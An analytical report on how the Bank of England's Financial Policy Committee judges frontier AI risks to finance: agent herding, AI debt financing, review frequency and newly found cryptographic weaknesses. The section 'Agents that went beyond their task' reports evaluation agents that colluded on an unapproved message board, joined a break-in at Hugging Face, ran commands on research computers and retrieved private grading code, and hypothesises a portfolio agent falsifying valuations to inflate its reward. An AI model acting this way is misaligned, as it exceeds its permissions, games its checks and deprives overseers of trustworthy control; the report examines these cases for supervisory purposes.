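The Bank of England began describing its tests in public after MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised its approach as "wait and see". Breeden (2026) rejected that description in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations, and working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

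The Bank had already run stress simulations in several rounds, in which financial firms react as they learn what the others have done. This method can reveal that ten firms all plan to sell to the same buyer. But it depends on firms being able to say what they would do, and a firm can't do that if it can't predict how its own AI agent would act. The alternative is to put agents into an artificial market and observe how they behave.

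The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched Project Logos on 4 June 2026. Its Innovation Hub is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, look for what drives correlated behaviour, and test how far agents amplify stress. They also plan to try interventions that might change the agents' behaviour.

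The comparison with rule-based agents matters because, if prices crash in both versions, the cause may be the design of the market rather than the language models. Researchers could also change one thing at a time, such as the share of agents that use the same model. Unlike general warnings about herding, a result like "selling becomes self-reinforcing once 60% of funds share a model" would give the FPC something to monitor.

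The results will be harder to apply to a real market. Funds keep their agents' instructions, data and risk limits secret, and those details may matter more than the choice of model. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises the market as a simulation. By the time the researchers finish a study, firms may have moved to newer models. Business Quarter's account of the November assessment describes Logos as ongoing and gives no findings from it.

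Breeden has suggested two kinds of protection that such simulations could examine. One is to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. For example, a fund's agent might accept a slightly worse price to sell more slowly in a falling market. But rivals' agents could then sell first, so no fund has much reason to adopt such a rule alone, and a regulator would probably have to require it of everyone.

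The other protection is a mechanism, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty models cause a meltdown. A pause would give the slow-moving pension fund time to decide to buy. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes, and a company that needs to sell gilts to make payments would be unable to do so. If agents had become the main buyers as well as the main sellers, switching them off could leave the market with very few participants.

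*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) wrote for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or reliably predict the agents. Prices would then be harder to interpret, and a central bank would be at a disadvantage when dealing with the market. Brunnermeier's remedies include simpler central bank rules, less deliberate ambiguity about policy, and separate markets that preserve a human fallback.

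The claim that people could not understand an agent even in principle is stronger than the evidence requires. A regulator can limit the size of an agent's positions without knowing its reasons, as it does with a secretive hedge fund. The case for a human fallback is stronger, because it depends only on the possibility that firms will have to switch their agents off. But keeping separate markets for humans and agents is expensive. Most trading would probably go to the faster market, and the human one might be too small to help in a crisis.

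### Agents that went beyond their task

So far, nearly all of these agents have done what their owners wanted. In her June speech, Breeden also said that agents' objectives could drift from the original goals, a form of what AI researchers call misalignment. According to the November assessment, flows could also speed up and liquidity could tighten even when each system follows its intended objectives. A bank therefore has to control its own agents, and somebody has to watch what many banks' agents do together. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of both kinds of control failing.

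OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with a large number of agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Five agents also built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

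Communication between the agents matters most for a financial authority. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving, we would expect about one to do so, and a bank could plan for that. Once the agents could share what they had found, their failures were no longer independent. A bank that runs hundreds of agents and assesses the risk of each one separately could overlook the risk of many failing together.

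An AI agent that manages a portfolio might be rewarded for its measured return, which depends on valuations and risk reports from elsewhere in the bank. If the agent can reach those systems, it could increase its reward by altering the figures. The firm would see excellent performance until somebody checked the underlying assets. Human traders have hidden losses in much the same way.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to the common description of the agents as "going rogue" because it treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed the breach. Developers train agents to persist with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had given these agents considerable freedom in how they carried out theirs. The argument also applies well to banks. Although a supervisor can't discipline a model, it can ask who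 decided what the model could access and why nobody noticed when it exceeded that access.

### What would make such a failure systemic

The break-in did not threaten any vital financial service. For a similar failure to do so, the agents would need, among other things, real authority over payments, trades or the records behind them. Only 2% of the surveyed firms had agents with broad autonomy, but an agent with limited permissions may find a way to gain more, as OpenAI's did. The current limits on agents therefore protect the financial system only to the extent that other software enforces them.

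The failure would also have to reach many firms, or a firm that others can't replace. All the agents in the July incident worked for one developer. Agents at rival banks run on separate networks and have competing goals, so a secret message board between them is much less likely. They could still fail together if they used the same model and a faulty update changed its behaviour everywhere. Work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji suggests that trading algorithms can coordinate without a message board, through prices that all of them can see.

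Finally, firms would have to be unable to stop the agents and carry on without them in time. A bank whose staff can still make payments by hand can switch off a faulty agent and accept some delay. After several years of relying on agents, it may no longer have those staff. Breeden doubts that firms can realistically keep a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. A bank could still rehearse a day without its agents, and its supervisors could ask how many critical payments it completed.

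## The financing of AI as a separate source of risk

AI can disrupt finance when hackers use it or when AI agents malfunction. Investors can also lose money on AI when every system works as intended, for instance because a company built more data centres than its customers needed. Even a bank that uses no AI can lose money this way if it holds an AI company's bonds. Headlines often merge the two risks, but assessing them requires different evidence. A hacking test, for example, can't show whether a data centre will earn enough to repay its lenders.

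EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey, in a speech in Zurich on 9 November 2026, warned that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never come, and said separately that frontier AI has increased the risk of cyber attacks. He also credited AI investment with helping the UK economy to hold up better than expected, so a sudden end to that investment would also hurt the economy.

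### Two channels and four factors

In July the FPC described two "macrofinancial" channels through which AI could affect financial stability via markets and lending. One is the financing of infrastructure, because companies that borrow to build data centres may later struggle to repay the money. The other is the pace and extent of adoption, which determines how soon businesses and households pay enough for AI to justify the investment. The timing matters because companies must repay their debts on fixed dates, even if the revenue from AI arrives later.

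The Bank of England's July report lists four factors that affect both channels:

1. AI companies' capacity to build the infrastructure, which depends on chips, electricity and water.
2. The ability and willingness of capital markets to pay for it, and AI's effect on how finance flows around the economy.
3. What AI can do, including whether it can carry out tasks reliably at speed and scale.
4. Decisions by businesses and individuals about when and how to adopt it.

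A problem with any of the four can undo progress on the others. A model might be good enough to replace a company's software but cost too much to run because each task requires a long chain of reasoning. Or customers might be ready to pay while the data centre waits for a grid connection. Bank staff plan to follow all four through technical developments, adoption surveys, and labour market and financial data. The FPC set no thresholds for them, as with its cyber scenarios.

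### Concentration in share indices

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, makes up about half the value of the world's stock markets. In June 2026 AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022. American AI companies therefore made up roughly a quarter of the value of the world's stock markets, and someone with £10,000 in a global index fund had about £2,500 invested in them, perhaps without knowing it.

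Bank of England staff had already examined the danger in *All chips in!* (2025), noting that AI shares often trade at prices that imply high future earnings growth. But AI does not fully explain why shares are expensive. Even without the 30 companies most affected by AI, US shares in June were about as expensive relative to past earnings as at any time since 2007.

Borrowing can make a fall in share prices steeper. Hedge funds' borrowing from banks to hold shares had grown by about 40% in a year. Some exchange-traded funds also use leverage, and they have to buy when the market rises and sell when it falls. A fund with $100 of investors' money that promises twice the market's daily return holds $200 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $180 and its investors' money has shrunk to $80. To hold twice its investors' money again, it has to sell $20 of shares while the market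 is falling.

AI shares were much more volatile by November. On 10 November, Breeden described the sell-off so far as orderly and not an urgent problem. A macroprudential committee is not responsible for protecting shareholders from losses, and a gradual fall from excessive prices could even make the system safer. Shortly afterwards, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, before prices partly recovered, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified the November moves by cutting their borrowing, but that other markets were little affected.

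### Circular financing

In circular financing, a technology company invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the investor's products. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. If other customers buy $20 billion of chips, the chip maker reports sales of $30 billion, but a third of that is money it invested in the developer. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its stake.

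These deals can be sound if the developer later earns enough from its own customers to turn the chip maker's money into real demand. Outsiders can't easily tell in advance whether it will, and the ECB warned in November that circular financing was making underlying demand hard to gauge. In July the FPC gave no estimate of how much revenue depended on such arrangements, but it pointed out that five "hyperscalers" (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which build the largest data centres, provide much of the revenue of chip makers and other suppliers. A cut in their spending would therefore reduce earnings at many companies at once. By November, the Bank of England was describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

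### Debt on and off the balance sheet

Until 2025, AI companies could pay for most of their investment from their own profits. They then began to spend more than they earned, and their spending kept growing. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler investment in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by July 2026.

The FPC worries more about debt than about shares. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centres that turn out to be worth $6 billion. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $4 billion. If the company borrowed $8 billion of it, shareholders lose their $2 billion and lenders lose another $2 billion. Some lenders may have borrowed too, and their losses may force them to sell other assets or stop lending to unrelated businesses. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg,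 2026) reports that the ECB drew both comparisons because AI financing has shifted rapidly into debt.

The hyperscalers owed only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade (safer) corporate debt at the end of 2025, but they accounted for over 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. In November, the Bank estimated that their bond issues would exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide. The 15% figure covers only the US dollar market, so the two shares do not show a decline. They may also cover different companies, since *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) includes SpaceX among the hyperscalers in the November report. A broader count of AI debt had already reached about $450 billion by the start of October, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina,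 2026).

Companies can also take on obligations that don't appear as debt in their accounts. A hyperscaler might have a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrow money to build a data centre, which the hyperscaler then leases for 15 years. The vehicle owes the debt, but its lenders rely on the hyperscaler's rent. In July the FPC linked the growth of these structures to the hyperscalers' shrinking free cash flow, the money left after investment. In November the Bank estimated the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion in total. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and does not measure losses.

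A similar American total is easy to misread. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate that seven companies had over $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations, which had grown faster than their debt. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the number from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. The $3 trillion is also a maximum, with no discount for payments due many years from now.

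That is a good reason not to treat the whole sum as money at risk, but leases and orders still carry risk. A company usually owes rent on a data centre even if it has no use for it, whereas it pays out on a guarantee only if somebody else fails to pay. The risk depends on how much the companies must pay each year compared with what they would earn if demand is weaker than expected, which the headline totals don't show.

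### Long loans and short-lived chips

Most of the AI debt companies had issued by July ran for more than ten years, because investors in the largest bond markets prefer long-term debt. It had mainly paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. That may change. JP Morgan estimated that AI chips would need over $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in equal parts over 15 years. If the chips are obsolete after five years, the company still owes $6.7 billion on equipment that earns nothing, and it must also pay for replacements. If the chips last ten years, it still owes $3.3 billion when they wear out. A five-year loan would avoid the problem, but the company would repay $2 billion a year instead of $0.7 billion, and fewer investors want to make short loans.

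The FPC found mixed evidence on how long chips stay useful. Rapid innovation makes old ones obsolete sooner, but shortages have kept them in demand. The buildings also carry some risk, because a data centre that can't power or cool the latest chips may lose its best tenants. By November, uncertainty about the pace of data-centre building was adding to swings in asset prices.

### The Bank's 45% scenario

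Bank staff worked out what might happen to the UK if investors decided that AI would be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. In the scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the dollar weakens persistently. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers, widen by 3.5 percentage points. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points.

| Source of the effect | Share of the effect | Approximate fall in UK GDP |
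|---|---|---|
| Wider credit spreads | About 50% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Lower share prices | About 36% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Everything else | About 14% | 0.3 percentage points |

The UK suffers heavily even though few AI companies are listed in London, because financing conditions worsen for everyone. A British manufacturer that has to refinance £100 million of debt at 9.5% instead of 6% pays £3.5 million more a year, even if it has nothing to do with AI. It may cancel a new factory or cut jobs to find the money.

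Staff judged that UK banks could withstand this because the economic damage was no worse than in the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test and a 2024 test, and banks had proved resilient to both. The argument is sound for losses on mortgages and business loans, which depend heavily on how deep a recession is, whatever caused it.

Two recessions of the same depth can hurt different lenders, so comparing their effects on GDP doesn't show how a bank would fare if it had lent unusually large amounts to data centres, or to funds that lend to them. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The FPC warned that financial firms might not know the full extent of their exposure, because AI companies raise money in so many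 ways.

The speed of the fall matters too. A 45% fall spread evenly over six quarters is about 9.5% a quarter, which gives leveraged investors time to reduce their positions. They would find it much harder to cope if most of the fall came within two weeks.

### Strain in government bond markets

In the staff's scenario, government debt rises relative to GDP, but the markets for US Treasury bonds and gilts keep working well. The FPC acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure. The assumption that they keep working well is the most important limitation of the result, because investors' hopes for AI also support the value of government debt.

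Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and otherwise balances its budget. If the economy grows by 4.5% a year in cash terms, the debt falls to about 95% of GDP after ten years. If it grows by only 3.5%, the debt rises to about 105%. Investors who had counted on AI for the extra percentage point of growth might then demand higher interest, which would make the debt grow faster.

Hedge funds could spread the trouble more quickly, because a fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell gilts to repay its lenders. If those sales raised gilt yields, the government would be less able to support households and businesses just as they needed it.

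Government bond yields could also fall. Investors often buy these bonds when share prices drop, and a collapse in AI investment would reduce the demand for capital, which the Bank thinks may be pushing up real interest rates. The staff's assumption is therefore reasonable, but much of their reassuring conclusion depends on it.

Events in the autumn gave some support to both views. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields, but the gilt market functioned well and spillovers were limited. The FPC nevertheless judged in September that several financial vulnerabilities had become more likely to cause trouble together since its previous meeting, and in November that this risk had grown again, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

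### How the two risks can pull apart or meet

Better models can make AI investments safer and cyber attacks more dangerous. If a new model can reliably do a week of skilled programming, more businesses will pay for it and its developer will find it easier to repay its debts. The same model may also be better at breaking into a bank. A committee that combined the two risks in a single measure might see no change, even though one had fallen sharply and the other had risen sharply.

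If progress stalled, AI shares would probably fall, but criminals would keep the tools they already had. Cheap open-weight models could make both risks worse by helping attackers and drawing customers away from the paid services whose revenue is supposed to repay the debt.

Rapid progress in AI can also cause financial losses. In early 2026 investors marked down software companies because they feared that new AI models would undermine those companies' businesses. A lender with no loans to AI companies could still lose money on a borrower whose business AI had made obsolete.

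The financial failure of an AI company could disrupt banks' operations. If a developer ran out of money and shut down a model that many banks used, those banks would all have to replace it at once. A larger company might buy the developer and keep the service running, but the banks would have no control over whether that happened.

A serious incident could also trigger both risks. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Governor listed a loss of public trust as a threat to AI investment. Suppose attackers use an AI model to stop payments at several banks. Investors might expect lawsuits, tighter rules and slower adoption, and sell AI shares the same morning. Funds that had borrowed to buy those shares would face margin calls while some of their banks couldn't send payments.

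Such a link greatly raises the chance of the two happening together. Suppose a major cyber incident and an AI crash each had a 5% chance in a given year. If they were independent, both would happen in the same year about once in 400 years. If an incident raised the chance of a crash to 30%, both would happen in the same year about once in 67 years. These probabilities are invented because nobody has reliable ones. The FPC recognised in July that cyber attacks could coincide with other stresses and amplify them, but the 45% scenario starts with disappointment about AI's profits, not with an attack. Banks' resilience to that scenario is therefore weak evidence that the system could cope with a market crash and a payments outage in the same week.

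## How often the judgement is revisited and what changes it

The FPC reconsiders its view of AI, along with every other risk, about once a quarter. The law requires at least four rounds of meetings a year. The committee publishes a Record within days of each round, although the Act allows six weeks, and an FSR in the summer and near the end of the year. It announces the dates well ahead. For example, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), published in December, gave the dates of the next meeting and the next Record.

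| Meeting | Days since the previous meeting | Record published | FSR that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November and 1 December 2025 | – | 2 December | Yes |
| 27 March 2026 | 116 | 1 April | No |
| 26 June 2026 | 91 | 7 July | Yes |
| 25 September 2026 | 91 | 30 September | No |
| 19 November 2026 | 55 | 26 November | Yes |

The quarterly meetings are unevenly spaced. Nearly four months passed between the December and March meetings, but only eight weeks between September and November. The Bank of England's December 2025 Financial Stability Report generally used data available on 24 November, eight days before it was published.

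Staff monitor frontier AI between meetings. In their joint statement of May 2026 (FCA, 2026), the authorities promised to "continue to actively monitor frontier AI developments". In July the Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre meet financial firms with access to advanced models, according to Business Quarter. Bank staff may therefore hear quickly that a new model is finding flaws in banks' code, but the FPC's formal view stays the same until the committee meets.

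### The judgements from April 2025 to November 2026

The FPC's April 2025 paper mainly described four channels through which AI could affect the financial system. By December 2025, the committee's headline judgements included AI, but as an investment risk. The Bank of England's December Record described many asset prices as "materially stretched", particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. The committee was also worried about cyber attacks, but the December FSR linked their higher likelihood to geopolitical tension, according to Commons (2025) in *BOE Sees Increased Financial Stability Risks*.

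In March 2026 the committee judged that financial firms' use of advanced AI did not yet present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". According to the Bank of England's March Record, the change could be sudden because, as the technology improves, many cautious firms could decide at about the same time that the gains outweigh the risks.

The judgement in the Bank of England's June Record was much stronger, but its wording varies within the document. According to the headline judgements, rapid progress in frontier AI presents "a significant increase" in the risks to financial stability. In the account of the discussion, recent advances "could pose material risks". The opening summary also treats the increase as a fact, so the firmer wording is probably the better guide to what the committee meant. The evidence behind the judgement was mostly about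 what new models could do, including the tests of Mythos Preview.

By September the committee had evidence that increasingly autonomous models had taken unexpected actions during third-quarter tests with weakened safeguards. The FPC said this reinforced its July view of frontier AI, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). "Reinforced" could mean that the committee thought the risk was higher than in June, or only that it was surer of its earlier estimate.

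The overall judgement worsened in September because the committee thought several financial vulnerabilities had become more likely to cause damage at the same time. It cited a combination of threats, including AI and renewed conflict in the Middle East (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). It is unclear how much of the change was due to AI.

The Bank published the September Record on the same day as an article in which Bailey, the Governor, went further than the committee had in June. The June Record mentioned early signs that AI was helping to develop future AI systems, but described fully autonomous self-improvement as unproven. According to Ingham, Bailey wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves through "recursive learning", and warned that this could reduce society's ability to oversee them. Bailey wanted rigorous testing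 before and after models are deployed, and thought a formal regulatory framework was the wrong place to start. The article set out his own argument, and the other committee members did not have to agree to its wording.

In November the FPC judged that recent developments "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". Financial News lists what had changed since July: the conflict was still disrupting energy supplies, investors were more worried about government debt, and expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly. The banks looked strong. In the third quarter they lent 9% more to UK households and firms than in the same quarter of 2025, and few loans were going bad. The committee therefore supported a modest cut in capital requirements, but warned that reducing them "much further would risk financial instability".

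The November FSR repeated the warning about cyber attacks, according to Dow Jones, and stressed that open-weight models could make advanced AI "more readily available and useful to malicious actors". Business Quarter reports that the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to increase with the agents' authority.

The committee's assessment of cyber risk from AI therefore rose sharply once, in June, and changed much less afterwards. The risk itself may have kept rising without the wording showing it, since the committee had few terms left that were stronger than "significant increase" and never gave a level from which readers could measure further increases. It could solve this by rating the risk on a five-point scale at each meeting. The ratings would be subjective, but readers could at least see whether the committee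 had changed its mind.

### Scheduled reviews, events and changes of framework

A scheduled review makes the committee look at a risk even if nothing dramatic has happened. In its scheduled March assessment, about a year after the April 2025 paper, the FPC went back to the four channels to see what had changed. Such reviews suit risks that build up slowly, such as banks coming to depend on one model, where no single date marks the point at which too many of them do.

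An event can change the judgement by giving the committee new evidence. Bailey was already warning about Mythos in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said in a joint statement on 15 May that such capabilities, in the wrong hands, "amplify cyber threats" to financial stability, among other things. The new models changed what the FPC discussed, but it still agreed its judgement at its scheduled meeting on 26 June, six weeks after the statement.

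Something similar happened in the summer. Martin reports that Bailey's letter as chair of the Financial Stability Board, published on 31 August, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. By then, models being tested at several AI companies and at AISI had targeted outside systems without permission. The FPC, which Bailey also chairs as Governor, did not meet until 25 September, so the public heard his ranking of the risk almost a month before it could read the committee's view.

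When the committee changes its framework, it also changes what it counts as evidence. In March the FPC mostly asked whether financial firms were using advanced AI. In June it asked how fast the models were improving, how soon criminals would get them and how well firms would adapt. Low adoption by banks and a sharp increase in the danger from attackers could both have been true at once, so part of the apparent shift in judgement between March and June comes from asking different questions. The rest reflects new evidence, because in April Mythos Preview completed an attack that no earlier model could.

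The June Record also raised questions that could change the framework again, such as how resilient smaller technology suppliers should be and whether firms need shared infrastructure to recover from a severe attack. The Bank may also widen its methods. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials were considering AI turmoil for the next system-wide exploratory scenario, in which banks, funds and other firms work through the same imagined crisis. They had not decided, and other topics were possible.

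These exercises are slow. The Bank published the scenario for its current exercise, on private markets, in June 2026 and expects to finish in 2027. An exercise this long can show how firms would react to one another's asset sales, but its assumptions about what AI can do may be badly out of date by the time the results appear.

### Whether the cycle is fast enough

One way to test the review cycle is to compare it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months.

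| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.35 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

If the best model could handle a 16-hour task at one meeting, the faster pace would raise that to about 27 hours after three months and about 45 hours after six, when the next FSR was due. The slower pace would raise it to about 22 hours after three months and 29 after six.

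These figures measure how outdated a description of the models becomes. They don't measure how much the risk to banks has grown, since a model might need only a small improvement to get past the last obstacle in an attack, or might improve a great deal without getting past it. Progress also comes in jumps, and the committee could not have anticipated AISI's Zero Energy results from a smooth curve.

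Whether three months between meetings is too long depends on what someone could do with an earlier answer. If a bank needs two years to replace an old payments system, an FPC warning that comes six weeks late delays completion by about 6%. But if attackers are using a new flaw within days, even monthly meetings would be too slow, and the bank has to act on advice from its supplier or the National Cyber Security Centre. The frequency of meetings matters most for decisions that take weeks or months, such as whether to recommend that the PRA change its rules.

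The May statement shows that the authorities can give firms urgent advice without waiting for the FPC. It also shows a drawback of the FPC's cycle. For six weeks, the authorities were telling firms that frontier AI increased the threat to financial stability, while the FPC's latest formal judgement was the milder one from March.

The committee's reviews may become less frequent. In March it argued for lowering the legal minimum from four rounds of meetings a year to three. It said this would give staff and members more flexibility to work on long-term problems while preserving its ability to respond to shocks. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double between meetings under a schedule of three evenly spaced rounds. In the same Record, the committee said it expected risks from AI to grow, potentially rapidly. The Bank had also reduced the frequency of its main test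 of bank capital from once a year to once every two years.

Dropping a round of meetings would free staff to study how AI agents trade, and the law would still allow extra meetings. But the committee would have to recognise in time that it needed one. The risk of missing a fast-moving problem seems greater than the benefit of dropping a round, unless the committee also decides in advance what would trigger an extra meeting.

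### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a rule that requires the committee to review its judgement after a specified event. For example, the FPC could promise to reconsider its judgement within two weeks if AISI reported that a model had broken into a network with active defenders. It could set another trigger for when attackers typically exploit serious flaws faster than large banks can patch them.

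The main advantage of a rule is that it makes an awkward decision harder to put off. A committee that has just published a reassuring report may be reluctant to revise it a month later, and each member may wait for someone else to raise the matter. Its triggers would also make the judgement easier to check. If a trigger were met and the committee kept its view, it would have to explain why, much as a regulator does when it declines a "comply or explain" Recommendation.

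If the FPC met whenever an indicator gave a warning, the obvious problem would be false alarms. Suppose it watches ten indicators, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false signal in any month. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 40%, so the committee would meet unnecessarily about once every two and a half months. Waiting for two indicators to give a warning together would reduce the chance to about 9% a month, or roughly one false alarm a year, but the committee could then miss a real danger that showed up in only one.

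Triggers based on tests also work only while the tests continue. When AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026, a committee that relied on them would have received few signals and might have taken their absence as reassuring. Such a committee would also need a trigger that prompts a review when evidence is missing.

### The case for a steady rhythm

The Bank announces the date and hour of each FSR in advance, so nobody learns anything from the fact that one is published. But if the FPC issued an emergency statement, investors and depositors would know before reading it that the committee had found something too serious to leave until its next meeting. A badly timed warning could therefore cause the loss of confidence that the FPC fears.

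A regular schedule also leaves time to discover that evidence is weak. Testers sometimes find after a few weeks that a model cheated, or that they gave it the wrong tools. If the FPC raised its assessment on the day of a striking result and lowered it a month later, banks would learn to ignore the first announcement. Waiting also helped the committee judge market movements at its November meeting. AI shares had fallen sharply and partly recovered by the time the FSR came out, and the committee could report that the damage elsewhere had been limited.

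These arguments are stronger against sudden public statements than against early meetings. The FPC could use triggers to call a private discussion, then list in its next Record which triggers had been met and what it had concluded. Its members would see the new evidence quickly without depositors being frightened, and outsiders could still check whether the FPC had followed its own rules. In an emergency, it could publish sooner.

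### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026, sixteen days after the FPC's last meeting of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, according to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms.

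Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, it can be practically impossible to work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given result. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing the calculation, every program that uses the method is exposed, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Firms then have to replace the method. A bank can't do that alone, because the banks and payment systems it exchanges messages with have to support the new method too.

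A replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. It is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory quickly reverse some of the calculations that today's cryptography relies on. It runs on ordinary computers, and the American standards body NIST has published standards for it. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier.

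Three days earlier, the US government had urged organisations to speed up the same move. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A bank that rents computing from one of these four may get part of the change from its supplier, but it still has to deal with old systems in its own buildings.

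The FPC's July report had already offered advice on post-quantum migration, but the urgency is new. The usual case for migrating depends on when powerful quantum computers arrive, and plans made on that basis can be slow. The National Cyber Security Centre's timetable of March 2025 gave organisations until 2028 to find where they used the old cryptographic methods and make a plan, until 2031 to make the most important changes, and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish about eight years before 2035, but they are young companies with modern systems, and a large bank could not simply copy their schedule.

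A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why an earlier threat matters even if it is still years away. Attackers can copy encrypted files now and read them later, so some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the years until someone can break the old method.

Suppose a bank must keep customer records secret for ten years and needs six years to migrate to new encryption. If the old encryption stays secure for 20 years, the bank has four years to spare. If AI research cuts that to 12 years, the records that the bank encrypts from the third year to the sixth will become readable while they still need protection. Payment instructions are less exposed to this risk, since a criminal can't forge today's payment with an attack discovered 12 years from now. To protect them, the bank only has to finish migrating before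 the attack becomes possible. These numbers are invented, and the joint statement gives no basis for estimating the real ones.

The episode is awkward for a committee that meets quarterly. If the FPC follows its 2026 pattern, it will next meet in late March 2027, sixteen weeks after the announcement. Its next FSR would appear in July, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved all their own systems. But if the committee had held an emergency meeting in December, it could have said little in public. Members could hardly say how exposed UK payments were without naming the algorithms, which could help an attacker.

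A trigger based on AISI's cyber ranges would not have helped either, because the discoveries were mathematical and came from models that nobody outside the companies could use. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A central bank can therefore depend on another country's government, or its own security agencies, to learn of such a risk before the public does. The Act lets the FPC withhold sensitive information from its Record, so a reader can't tell from an unchanged judgement whether the committee was unaware of a weakness or was keeping it secret.

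Secrecy gives banks time to prepare, but nobody knows how much. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies are restricting access to cryptographic research. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else could find the same weaknesses independently.

Banks can start without knowing which algorithms are weak, because the first step is to list every system that uses cryptography and every outside firm that must change at the same time. Supervisors can ask for those lists before the FPC meets in March, and the committee could then decide whether the financial sector needs an earlier deadline than 2035. Before the announcement, the authorities had also scheduled a December exercise to practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once, according to Business Quarter.

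## How an assessment becomes supervisory action

The FPC does not supervise banks, so its view of frontier AI can change what a bank does only if other bodies, mainly the PRA and the FCA, act on it. Their supervisors can question a bank's managers, examine its plans and penalise it for breaking rules. The authorities began pressing firms about frontier AI in spring 2026, and the FPC added its support that summer.

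### From test results to advice

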